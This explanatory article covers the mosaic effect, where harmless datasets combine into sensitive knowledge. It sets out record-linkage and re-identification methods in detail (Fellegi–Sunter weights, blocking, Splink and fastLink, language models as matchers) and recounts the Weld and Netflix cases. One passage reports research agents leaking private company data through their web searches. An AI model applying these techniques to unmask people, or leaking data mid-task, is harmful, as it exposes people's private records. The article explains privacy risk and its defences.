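# Dangerous capabilities from combining harmless datasets with AI

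## What does it mean for harmless datasets to become dangerous together?

The mosaic effect occurs when combining individually harmless pieces of information reveals something sensitive. The pieces may be tables of personal records, search queries, shipping logs or scientific data. Courts, intelligence agencies and database engineers have worried about the effect for decades, mostly with a human analyst in mind. Artificial intelligence makes combining information easier, since a language model can read and compare far more material than an analyst has time for. A model trained on many sources at once may also learn something that does not appear in any one of them.

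### An invented join

Suppose a clinic removes the names from its patient list and publishes the rest for research.

| Birth date | Postcode | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1971 | 4107 | F | Epilepsy |
| 2 June 1988 | 4107 | M | Hepatitis C |
| 30 September 1959 | 4112 | F | Asthma |

The town, meanwhile, keeps a public register of residents.

| Name | Birth date | Postcode | Sex |
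|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler | 14 March 1971 | 4107 | F |
| Tomas Brandt | 2 June 1988 | 4107 | M |
| Daniel Okoye | 2 June 1988 | 4107 | M |
| Ines Moreau | 30 September 1959 | 4115 | F |

The clinic list shows only that some woman of a certain age in postcode 4107 has epilepsy. The register gives Ruth Adler's birthday and postcode, which her neighbours already know. Matching the three shared columns links Ruth Adler's name to epilepsy, a connection neither table contains alone.

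The other rows match less clearly. The hepatitis record fits two men, Brandt and Okoye, so if the register is complete, each is equally likely to be the patient. The match could harm both of them, although only one is ill. The asthma record fits nobody. Perhaps Ines Moreau has moved, a clerk mistyped a postcode, or the patient is someone else who never registered. Even the match to Adler assumes that the register isn't missing another woman with her birthday and postcode.

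Birth date, postcode and sex are quasi-identifiers here, meaning facts that do not identify anyone alone but can do so in combination. The register is auxiliary data, which is outside information that the person doing the matching already has or can find. A newspaper story or the memory of a colleague's birthday party would also count. Record linkage is deciding which records in different datasets describe the same person or thing. This is easy when fields match exactly, but when names are misspelt or addresses are old, a program has to weigh each agreement and disagreement as evidence. Re-identification is the last step, attaching a real identity to a record whose name and other direct identifiers had been removed.

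The voter register is the realistic part of the example. In *Minimizing Disclosure Risk in HHS Open Data Initiatives*, a 2014 study for the US Department of Health and Human Services, Czajka, Schneider and colleagues noted that voter files typically contain name, address, gender and date of birth, and that these files figure prominently in past re-identifications.

### When the parts carry nothing

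Each of the two tables revealed a little by itself. In the extreme case, each part alone reveals nothing, as an example with two bits shows. Let S be a secret bit that is 1 if a company plans to sell a factory and 0 if it does not. An outsider thinks both are equally likely. A fair coin flip determines X, and Y = X XOR S, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 when its two inputs agree and 1 when they differ. One file contains X and another contains Y. The four possible cases are equally likely.

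| X | S | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

X alone is a random bit and doesn't help anyone guess the secret, S. Y alone doesn't help either. If Y is 1, for example, only the two middle rows are possible, and S is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so the odds are unchanged. Someone with both files can recover S by computing X XOR Y.

Mutual information puts this in numbers. Write H(S) for the uncertainty about S in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a known value. The mutual information I(A;S) is H(S) minus the uncertainty that remains after learning A. So:

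- I(X;S) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- I(Y;S) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- I(X,Y;S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Information theorists call this synergistic information, and both *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) and *Bits and Pieces* (2020) use XOR to illustrate it. The same method works for a longer secret, with one coin flip per bit, and cryptographers call this the one-time pad. An inspector who examines only the Y file will find noise, regardless of skill or computing power, so no procedure that checks datasets one at a time can guarantee that their combination is safe.

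Real datasets usually each leak a little, so the gap between what they reveal separately and what they reveal together is a matter of degree. Suppose that 1% of people nationally have epilepsy, and that comparing the clinic list with the population of postcode 4107 implies a rate of 2% there. A neighbour who knows only where Adler lives can use the list to raise their estimate of the chance that she has epilepsy from 1% to 2%. Joining the datasets raises it to near certainty. Going from 1% to certainty takes about 6.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100), and the list alone supplies one of them. An official who reviewed only the clinic list would see just that one bit and might reasonably approve the release.

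### Combination uplift

A matter of degree needs a measure. Call it combination uplift: how much better someone can do a harmful task with all the datasets and the AI together than with the best incomplete set of them. To compute it, take the success rate with everything, remove one piece at a time (the AI counts as a piece), and subtract the highest of the resulting rates:

Combination uplift = success with everything − best success with any one piece missing

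In a hypothetical case, an attacker wants to name the owners of 100 anonymous forum accounts. With the forum posts, a staff directory and a language model, the attacker names 60 correctly. Without the directory, the attacker names 5 correctly, and without the posts, only 1. With both datasets but no model, the attacker names 12 correctly in the same working hours. The model's uplift is 60 − 12 = 48 percentage points.

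The clinic tables score zero on this measure, because a spreadsheet joins them as well as any AI could. That zero does not make the tables safe. It means only that AI is not what makes them dangerous, and anyone who wants to know what the tables do to each other should drop the AI from the list of pieces and compute again. Redundancy produces another misleading zero. If the attacker has two copies of the town register from different websites, removing either one changes nothing, although the join still works. Substitutes therefore have to count as a single piece. (The same point should discourage anyone who hopes to prevent the join by withdrawing one copy.)

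Subtracting also helps remove lucky guesses, which can make up much of a raw score. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) asked six automated readers, four of them language models, 128 questions about sixteen synthetic companies, and found that always giving the most common answer would account for most of every reader's score.

### Why a harmless dataset can stop being harmless

Suppose the clinic published its list in 2015, when the register was a ledger in the town hall, and the town put the register online in 2020. The list would then become dangerous even though nothing in it had changed. Whether a dataset is harmless therefore depends on what else exists as well as on what the dataset contains.

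US open-data policy has recognized this since at least 2013, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in its memorandum *M-13-13* that information which does not identify anyone can become identifying whenever more information becomes public, in any medium and from any source. The memorandum's replacement, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, by OMB's then director, Young (2025), requires agencies to reassess the risk of re-identification before any new release. Cities have faced the same problem. In *Comments on FPF Seattle Open Data Draft Report*, Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018) highlighted the draft's recommendation that municipalities stop relying on fixed lists of identifying fields, along with Seattle's own rule of yearly risk assessments.

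Reassessment can stop a future release, but it does much less about data already released, because nobody can recall a dataset once the public has copies. Czajka and colleagues pointed out that an agency also doesn't control what other organisations and private individuals publish later. An official deciding on a release today is therefore predicting what data others will publish.

Better tools can make harmless data dangerous, just as adding new data can. A company's public footprint consists of registry filings, job advertisements, conference talks and customer stories, and Al Ameen observes that no one reads such a record as a whole. The record was harmless largely for that reason. A language model can read all of it and draw inferences that were always possible but never worth anyone's time.

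### The aggregation problem and the mosaic

Builders of secure databases knew a version of this as the aggregation problem, which arises when a collection of items needs a higher security classification than any item in it. *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the traditional example of an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the whole book is classified, presumably because it would reveal the size of the staff, which offices exist, or who has unusual skills. Ashby and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the agency never makes clear which of these it wants to protect.

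Sometimes the link between pieces of information is sensitive, rather than the quantity of information. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be open information, while the fact that this employee earns that salary is confidential. Database designers can handle links fairly well by storing the association under a stricter label than the two items it connects. Quantities gave them far more trouble. Ashby and colleagues report that it is difficult to get anyone to say how many units an Army list can name before it becomes secret. Some researchers thought rules based on quantity were altogether unsound.

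The clinic and the register pose a problem of links. In a classified database, one authority owns both ends of a link and can label the association, but here the clinic owns one table and the town owns the other, so nobody can label it. Much of the early research also assumed that an adversary would use only what the database held. Ashby and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since real adversaries also bring auxiliary data in the form of outside knowledge and common sense.

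The term "mosaic" comes from intelligence work. In *Halkin v. Helms*, Judge Robb (1978) wrote for a US appeals court that gathering foreign intelligence was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger affairs. Twenty-seven people and organisations who had opposed the Vietnam War were suing over the alleged interception of their messages, and the National Security Agency refused to say whose messages it had acquired. The court accepted the refusal because a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could combine its knowledge of that correspondence with the agency's answer, and so learn which circuits the agency was monitoring.

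Courts built a doctrine, the mosaic theory, on arguments of this sort. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, judged the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies applied it in ways no one could falsify. The same criticism applies to datasets, because almost any dataset would be dangerous in combination with some other dataset that might exist. A bare appeal to the mosaic effect could therefore justify withholding everything. Anyone who claims that a dataset is dangerous in combination ought to name the other datasets and say how much they add.

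The term passed from intelligence into open-data policy. Young's memorandum defines it as the risk that a data asset, combined with other available information, will compromise a protected interest such as privacy, national security or law enforcement. The memorandum was still in effect in February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025). Aid organisations use the term too. The United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data lists it in its glossary, with a definition taken from the US health department.

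Data.gov, the US government's public catalogue, opened in May 2009 with 47 datasets. Within about six months, security agencies were warning its staff that someone might combine them to learn, for example, how often trucks moved between government sites. Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014) reported that the catalogue had grown to more than 90,000 datasets, and that its director, Marion Royal, could recall one occasion when the staff had asked an agency to take another look. In the same year, Czajka and colleagues found no documented breach of any federal public-use file, and the experts they convened thought such files carried limited risk even in combination.

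This is good evidence that careful protection worked against the people who were trying at the time, but weaker evidence about what was possible. Czajka and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives may have been too low to prompt a serious attempt, and their experts worried more about poorly protected data from other organisations and about what people reveal on social media. All of this predates language models that can search and read such material cheaply.

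### Joining records and pooling training data

AI can bring datasets together when someone uses it or, earlier, when a developer trains it.

In the first case, the data stay separate until a person or a program joins them for a purpose. The program may be an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes how agents with access to calendars, contact lists, search engines and databases can combine the outputs of several tools to reach a sensitive conclusion that no single output contains. An agent can also reveal pieces of information that others then combine. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents 1,001 tasks, most of which mixed private company documents with web searches, and let an adversary see only the web queries. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of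 a grocer, Lee's Market, and then runs a search involving the figure 15%. The adversary correctly concludes that the grocer's online traffic grew by 15%.

Models of several families and sizes leaked often, and training them only to succeed at the task made the leaks worse. When Gurung and colleagues also penalised leaks during training, the share of runs in which a small model leaked fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%, so leaking was evidently not necessary for the task. The adversary in these tests saw every query, so they are a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday leakage.

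Pooling happens during training, when a developer mixes many datasets and the model's internal parameters are adjusted to fit all of them. This leaves no joined table for an inspector to find. The main case outside personal data is biology, where experiments are needed to test whether a model gains dangerous knowledge that is not stated in any of its sources.

To join records, an attacker has to obtain every dataset, while anyone with access to a trained model can benefit from data they have never seen. Taking a register offline prevents at least some future joins, but withdrawing a dataset after training does not change the trained model. Combination uplift is also harder to measure for pooled training data, because a clean comparison requires training a second model without the dataset in question, whereas repeating a match without one table may take minutes.

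## How does a program decide that two records describe the same person?

The clinic list and the town register were easy to join because both gave Ruth Adler's birth date and postcode in the same form. Most files are less consistent, and even a correct date may be written as 3/14/71 in one and 14 March 1971 in another. A program that requires exact agreement misses many true matches, but one that ignores every discrepancy links records that belong to different people.

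Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, found a way to weigh such evidence. To study whether hereditary disease affected how many children a family had, they had to link 34,138 births in British Columbia to the parents' marriages, among 114,471 marriage records. Even when a birth record and a marriage record belonged to the same couple, they disagreed on some detail about one time in ten. The researchers therefore gave rare agreements more weight than common ones. If both records give British Columbia as the birthplace of husband and wife, that is weak evidence of a match, since most local couples would fit. Agreement on Switzerland for one spouse and New Zealand for the other is much stronger evidence.

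They measured each piece of evidence as a base-2 logarithm of odds, so that a computer could add the evidence from separate fields. Ten units correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1. Their Datatron 205 computer found about 98.3% of the true matches (its recall), and 99.3% of the matches it proposed were correct (its precision).

### The weights

Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, turned the method into a general mathematical model, and current linkage software still runs on it. The model needs two probabilities for every field:

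- m is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person.
- u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a widely used open-source linkage program, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors and house moves reduce m below 1. Sex has a u of about 0.5, because two strangers have the same sex half the time.

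Each field in the comparison gets a match weight. The weight is log2(m/u) if the field agrees and log2((1−m)/(1−u)) if it differs, which is negative whenever m is larger than u. A missing value gets a weight of zero. The sum of the weights measures how strongly the whole comparison favours a match.

Suppose a program takes Ruth Adler's record from a hospital file, this time with her surname left in, and looks for her in a register of a million people that contains her exactly once. Reasonable values might be:

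| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.57 | −5.06 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 | −5.64 |
| Postcode | 0.85 | 0.0001 | +13.05 | −2.74 |

Before any comparison, the odds that a given register entry is Adler's are about one to a million, or −19.9 on the same scale. If all four fields agree, their weights add up to 36.2, and adding the −19.9 gives a total of about 16.2. Multiplying the ratios directly gives the same result. The product 190 × 24,250 × 1.98 × 8,500 is about 77.5 billion, and dividing it by a million gives odds of about 77,500 to 1.

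Now suppose Adler has moved and only the postcode differs. The total loses the 13.05 that a matching postcode would have added, and the mismatch subtracts a further 2.74. That leaves 20.4, just above the 19.9 needed for even odds. The probability that both records describe her falls from near certainty to 58%, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. A new surname would have lowered the odds less, to about 20 to 1, because a matching surname is weaker evidence than a matching postcode.

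The starting odds matter as much as the fields. In a village register of a thousand people, the same comparison with the wrong postcode would favour a match by more than 1,300 to 1. All these figures assume that Adler is in the register, which someone matching real files often cannot know.

Using a single u for all surnames is a simplification, since some names are far more common than others. Fellegi and Sunter gave formulas for treating each name separately. If one person in 100,000 has a particular surname, agreement on it has a weight of about 16.5 rather than 7.57, which is more than the weight for a shared birth date.

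### Two thresholds

Fellegi and Sunter allowed the program three decisions: link, non-link and possible link. The operator first sets how often the program may link records of different people and how often it may reject records of the same person. Those two rates fix an upper and a lower threshold. The program links pairs that score above the upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for the chosen error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. Winkler (2000), at the US Census Bureau, pointed out that this result depends on knowing the underlying probabilities, which people have to estimate in practice.

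If a hospital links records that are more than 99% likely to match and rejects those that are less than 1% likely to, Adler's old address puts hers in the middle. A clerk might then decide with the help of a phone call or a forwarding address. This kind of work used to take a lot of labour. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of slides from the Basque statistics office, compares two operations. The first was done entirely by clerks, and it took 3,000 of them six months, with a false match rate of 5%. In the second, in 1990, a computer matched 75% of the records. That operation took 200 clerks a month and a half, and its false match rate was 0.2%.

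Fellegi and Sunter noted that anyone willing to accept high enough error rates can make the two thresholds meet, which removes the middle band and the need for review. A hospital merging patient files has good reason not to do this, but a fraudster with a list of possible victims may not care about a few wrong names.

### Cleaning and blocking

Before scoring anything, the operator puts the files into a common format. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, a public account of how the UK ministry uses the software it built, lists steps such as converting text to upper case, standardising punctuation, deleting invalid postcodes and writing every birth date as year, month and day. Without this work, a date in the wrong format would count as a disagreement and lower Adler's score by about 20 units, from +14.57 to −5.06.

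Comparing every record in one file with every record in another takes a million comparisons for two files of 1,000 records, and a trillion for two files of a million (Jagadish, 2025, *Scaling Record Linkage*). Programs avoid most of these comparisons by blocking, which means comparing only pairs that share something, such as a postcode or a birth year.

Newcombe and colleagues grouped records into blocks by the surnames of both spouses, and their program compared only records in the same block. To allow for spelling differences, they used Soundex, which codes a name as its first letter and three digits for its later consonants, so Smith and Smyth both become S530. At least one surname differed in spelling in 4.4% of true links, but the codes differed in only 1.6%. The program missed that 1.6%, however well the rest of the records agreed.

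If the hospital blocks only on postcode, it will never find Adler after her move. The remedy is to block several times on different fields, so that the program compares two records if they share a postcode, a birth date or a surname. Newcombe and colleagues estimated that two more passes would cut the share of true matches they missed from 1.6% to about 0.16%, but decided that this was not worth the computer time. Computer time now costs little, so several passes are routine.

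### Names that almost agree

Treating "Brandt" and "Bradnt" as simply different would waste good evidence. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2019), in *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*, introduced fastLink, a free linkage package for the statistical language R, which scores such pairs with a measure called Jaro–Winkler. Their *Online Supplementary Information* (2018) sets out the formula. With c for the number of characters the two names share in roughly the same position, t for the number of swapped pairs among them, and |a| and |b| for the lengths of the names, the first step is:

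J = ⅓ × (c/|a| + c/|b| + (c − t)/c)

The second step rewards names that begin alike, since people seldom get the start of a name wrong. If the first ℓ letters agree, counting up to four, then with the usual setting:

Jaro–Winkler = J + 0.1 × ℓ × (1 − J)

"Brandt" and "Bradnt" contain the same six letters with one pair swapped, so their Jaro similarity, J, is ⅓ × (1 + 1 + 5/6), or 0.944, where 1 means identical. The Winkler adjustment raises the score to 0.961 because the names share their first three letters.

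The program then sorts scores into levels. With Winkler's recommended cut-offs of 0.88 and 0.94, "Brandt" and "Bradnt" count as nearly identical, "Smith" and "Smithson" as similar, and "Smith" and "Martinez" as different. Each level has its own m and u, and so its own weight. Similar names can therefore count as moderate evidence for a match, whereas a strict comparison would count them as evidence against one.

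### Learning m and u without an answer key

The worked example supplied m and u. In practice, they have to be estimated without knowing which pairs are true matches, since that is what the program is trying to find out. Fellegi and Sunter showed that the files themselves contain enough information to do this. With three independent fields, there are seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u, and the number of true matches. Counting how often pairs agree on each field, on each pair of fields, and on all three gives seven equations to solve for them.

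Current programs mostly use expectation-maximisation, which reaches an answer by repeated guessing:

1. Start with rough values for m, u and the share of pairs that match.
2. Use them to calculate each pair's probability of being a match.
3. Recalculate m and u, counting each pair in proportion to that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose step 2 gives one pair a 90% chance of being a match and another pair 10%, and only the first agrees on postcode. The pairs add up to one expected match, of which 0.9 agrees on postcode, so the new m is 0.9. They also add up to one expected non-match, of which 0.1 agrees, so the new u is 0.1. The method works because strangers rarely agree on several unrelated facts at once, so pairs that agree on nearly everything stand apart from the rest, and the program can learn from them what a true match looks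 like.

Linking two files therefore requires no labelled examples and no inside knowledge of either one, but the method is less reliable when true matches are scarce. In simulations where only 20% of the records in one file had a counterpart in the other, Enamorado and colleagues found that fastLink significantly underestimated its rate of false matches. Blocking on birth year reduced the bias but did not remove it.

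### Relatives at one address

Adding up the weights is valid only if the fields are independent among matching pairs of records and, separately, among non-matching pairs. Among records of different people, for example, sharing a surname should not make sharing a postcode more likely. Families violate this assumption because their members often share both.

In the register of a million, a u of 0.0001 for postcode means that about 100 other people share Adler's postcode. With a u of 0.005 for surname, the model predicts that an average of 0.5 of them will also share her surname by coincidence. If she lives with three relatives who share her surname, the number is about 3.5. Agreement on both fields is then seven times as common among non-matches as the model predicts, so their combined weight is too high by 2.8.

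Suppose Adler has a sister at the same address and the register lacks both women's birth dates. Surname, sex and postcode agree for both, so the program gives each sister odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76%. At most one of them can be the patient, but the basic model scores each pair of records separately. fastLink can apply a one-to-one rule afterwards, but that only forces a choice between two equal scores. Twins of the same sex who still live together agree on all four fields, so the program gives even the wrong twin odds of 77,500 to 1.

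Other fields also carry overlapping information. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, observes that two strangers with the same first name are more likely to share a last name, since both vary with ethnicity. Splink's home page, *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage*, warns about using city alongside postcode, because the postcode nearly determines the city and the program would count the same evidence twice.

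Fellegi and Sunter thought linkage was "quite robust" to such failures when the files held enough identifying information, but they warned that the weights would no longer translate into probabilities. If the register in the sisters example included birth dates, the right sister would have by far the highest score, even though the percentages were off. The ranking of possible matches is therefore more trustworthy than a figure such as "99.9% match".

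### What the open tools can link

Linking records on a national scale no longer requires a national computing facility. Splink's developers say it can link a million records in about a minute on a laptop, and more than 100 million on larger systems. The Ministry of Justice says it built the program because existing packages could not handle government files. It now uses Splink on records from prisons, probation and the courts, including 19.6 million from the older magistrates' court system. Court staff also use it to find the probation records of people who appear in court.

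fastLink is slower. In tests by Enamorado and colleagues on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, linking two files of 150,000 records took just under six hours on one processor core and under three on eight. They also linked two nationwide US voter files of more than 160 million records each, matching about 95% of voters, roughly 30 percentage points more than exact matching managed. A sparser link went less well. When they matched 51,184 survey respondents to a database of 5 million political donors, using names, addresses and gender, they estimated that under 1% of the matches were false but that about 17% of the true ones were missing.

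*Comparing the Linkage Performance of fastLink, Splink, and Match\*Pro* (Alexandersson, 2024) tested the three programs on 670,214 simulated records whose true matches were known. US cancer registries use Match\*Pro. The test ran on a desktop computer that was high-end in 2019.

| Program | True matches found, with Social Security numbers | False matches | True matches found, without them | False matches | Typical run time |
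|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splink | 95.0% | 4 | 87.7% | 3 | 20 minutes |
| fastLink | 86.6% | 19 | 80.7% | 109 | 4 hours |
| Match*Pro | 66.1% | 4 | 67.0% | 3 | 60 minutes |

Without Social Security numbers, Splink still found seven in eight true matches. It used first name, last name, sex, birth date, postcode and street address, all of which are easy to buy or look up. The low number of false matches is less impressive than it looks, because 98.5% of the test records had a true match and there were few strangers to confuse them with. The gap between Splink and fastLink is also partly due to their settings, because when Social Security numbers were left out, Alexandersson required an exact birth date match in fastLink but not in Splink.

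Settings can matter more than the choice of program. On real data, *Comparing record linkage software programs* found that four packages ranked the best pairs similarly when they compared text exactly. With inexact comparison, recall among the top-ranked pairs ranged from 0.04% to 93.36%. Operators may not know where their own recall falls in that range, because real files do not show which records belong to the same person. The Ministry of Justice has people label samples of pairs, but it does not treat the labels as the truth, because the labellers cannot be sure either and their answers vary.

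### Language models on structured records

A language model can read two records and judge whether they describe the same person. It needs no table of weights, and it can recognise that Bill is short for William without being given a rule. Much of the research tests this on shop products and academic citations. For example, the six public benchmarks in *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) cover electronics, software and publications. Such tests provide little evidence of how well a model matches records about people.

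*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from more relevant material. OpenSanctions merges sanctions lists, registers of politicians and company records from 293 sources. Its analysts had judged whether each of the benchmark's 755,540 pairs of entries referred to the same person or organisation. Smith and colleagues compared language models with the matcher OpenSanctions had been using, a statistical formula that combines 18 measures of similarity. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column below is calculated from their counts of each kind of error.

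| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 | Different entities wrongly joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "same" | 76.9% | 100% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Existing matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.1% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 4% |

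F1 scores understate the differences between the matchers. More than three-quarters of the pairs were true matches, and a third of all pairs were automatic ones that could only be matches, so even a program that labels every pair "same" scores 87%. The last column separates the matchers far better. The existing matcher wrongly joined most of the pairs that described different entities, partly because OpenSanctions had tuned it to catch every possible match and leave the checking to analysts. It gave a score of 0.98 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who shared a name but had different fathers and different national identity numbers.

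The language models also had weaknesses. They missed matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and sometimes rejected a true match because a date was off by one. They were instructed to answer "same" unless they found a contradiction. That rule suits a benchmark full of true matches, but it would be reckless in a search through strangers, where two people's records may be too sparse to contradict each other. The study did not include a Fellegi–Sunter program such as Splink, so it does not show how much a language model would add to a well-tuned one. This benchmark leaves little room for improvement because the best scores are close to the point where analysts' own mistakes would account for some of the errors.

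The main obstacle to comparing records with large language models is speed. On servers with eight graphics processors, the Llama model took about 25 seconds per pair and the DeepSeek model about 70. Two files of a million records each contain a trillion possible pairs, which would take one such server nearly 800,000 years at 25 seconds per pair. Commercial providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. If each pair takes 600 tokens and a provider charges $1 per million tokens, comparing a million pairs costs $600 and comparing a trillion costs $600 million.

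Language models therefore have not replaced the older methods. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) describes the typical pipeline as a blocking step that takes little compute, followed by a matcher that examines the surviving pairs. An operator can save more time and money by putting a Fellegi–Sunter program between the two and giving the language model only the pairs that program cannot settle, such as Adler with her old postcode. For structured records, the model's combination uplift lies mostly in these unsettled pairs. If a million pairs survive blocking and 1% of them fall between the thresholds, the Llama model would need about three days to read those 10,000 pairs, and a provider would charge six dollars at the price above.

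## How few facts are enough to single someone out?

Birth date, postcode and sex were enough to pick out Ruth Adler in an invented town. A rough calculation suggests that they would also pick out most Americans. About 25,000 birth dates cover nearly 70 years, there are two sexes, and the United States has about 33,000 ZIP codes. That makes 1.65 billion combinations for 330 million people, or an average of 0.2 people per combination. If people were distributed at random, with every combination equally likely, the chance of sharing one with nobody would be e^(−0.2), so about 82% of people would have a unique combination.

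### Two estimates from the census

Real people cluster in cities and college towns, so a better estimate has to start from census figures. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used the 1990 census and concluded that these three facts were likely to be unique for 87% of the US population. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, so population change between the two censuses does not explain the gap. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could only speculate about the cause.

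The most likely cause is Sweeney's counting rule. She divided the residents of each postal area into age bands and compared the size of each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. Ages 19 to 24, for example, allow 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a postal area had no more than 4,380 residents of those ages, she counted all of them as unique, and if it had more, she counted none. But people can share a combination even when there are more combinations than people. If 4,000 residents were spread at random over the 4,380 combinations, only about 1,600 would have one that nobody else shared. The rule also misses some unique people in bands with more residents than combinations, but evidently too few to make up for the overcount.

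Golle used a finer count. The 2000 census gives the number of males and females of each age, year by year, in every postal area. If n people share a sex, a birth year and a postal area, and birthdays fall evenly across the year, the expected number of people with a birthday to themselves is:

n × (364/365)^(n−1)

For 100 women of the same age in one area, the formula gives 76. For 400 women, it gives 134, or only a third of them. Adding up such groups across the country produces the 63%, which is the better estimate of the two. Golle's results also show how much depends on the detail of each fact:

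| Known in addition to sex | Unique within a postal area | Unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Birth month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

When a publisher replaces birth dates with birth years, very few people still have a unique combination of sex, birth year and postal area. For people under 50, the median group sharing all three has about 200 members.

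### The governor's hospital record

The best-known demonstration used these three facts. In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts distributed insurance claims for 135,000 patients. The data left out names but included birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes. Sweeney paid $20 for the list of 54,805 voters in Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. Six voters had Weld's birth date, and three of them were men. Of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could find his medical record.

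Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, re-examined the case in 2012 and objected to what he called "the myth of the perfect population register", according to the IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals. A voter list, like the register in Ruth Adler's town, may be missing someone, so the patient could have been an unregistered man with Weld's birth date and postal area.

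The objection is sound, and its size can be estimated. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, modelled the population of Massachusetts and put the chance that Weld was unique at 58%. The match was likelier to be right than that, because someone who picks at random between two candidates is right half the time. If λ is the average number of other people who share a description, then approximately:

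- chance that nobody else shares it = e^(−λ)
- chance that a match is correct = (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

A 58% chance of being unique implies a λ of about 0.54, and the second formula gives a 77% chance of a correct match. Sweeney's match was correct, but from the three facts alone she would have had about one chance in four of naming the wrong man. If the hospital file had also shown that the patient had five children, as Weld did, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

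### Unique in a sample

Publishers often release records for only some of the population, and a record can be unique in a sample without being unique in the population. Suppose 11 people share a description and a publisher releases a random 1% of all records. If one of the 11 is in the release, there is about a 90% chance that none of the other ten is in it (0.99 to the power of ten). The record will then look unique, but someone who matches it to one of the 11 has only one chance in 11 of being right. Some statisticians and companies have therefore argued that sampling gives people plausible deniability.

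Rocher and colleagues tested that argument. Their model learns from the sample how common each value is and how attributes such as age and marital status are related. It uses this to estimate the probability p that a random person fits a given description. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else fits it is (1 − p)^(n−1). They trained the model on 1% samples of populations whose full records they held, then checked its predictions against those records. When the model gave a record more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong 5% to 7% of the time. An attacker can therefore often tell which matches to trust, even though most of the population is missing from the file.

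The same model produced the much-quoted estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Sampling offers little protection against someone who knows that much. However, the figure is an estimate, not a count of people identified, and it assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes and that the file records them the same way. An attacker who knows only a birth date, sex and ZIP code can be much less sure of a match, as Weld's 77% illustrates.

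### Films, apps and places

Demographic files have a few fields that everyone fills in, whereas records of purchases, films or journeys have thousands of possible entries. Each person has only a few of these entries, and hardly any two people have the same ones.

In 2006, the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their program works in three steps:

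1. Compare what the attacker knows (some films, with approximate ratings and dates) with every record in the file.
2. Add up the agreements, giving each film a weight of 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it). A film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Accept the best record only if its score beats the second-best by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, report no match.

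The weights are based on the same reasoning as the extra credit Fellegi and Sunter gave to rare surnames. The third step matters because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the attacker's target was probably missing. To test this step, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again. With enough information about the target, the program usually reported no match.

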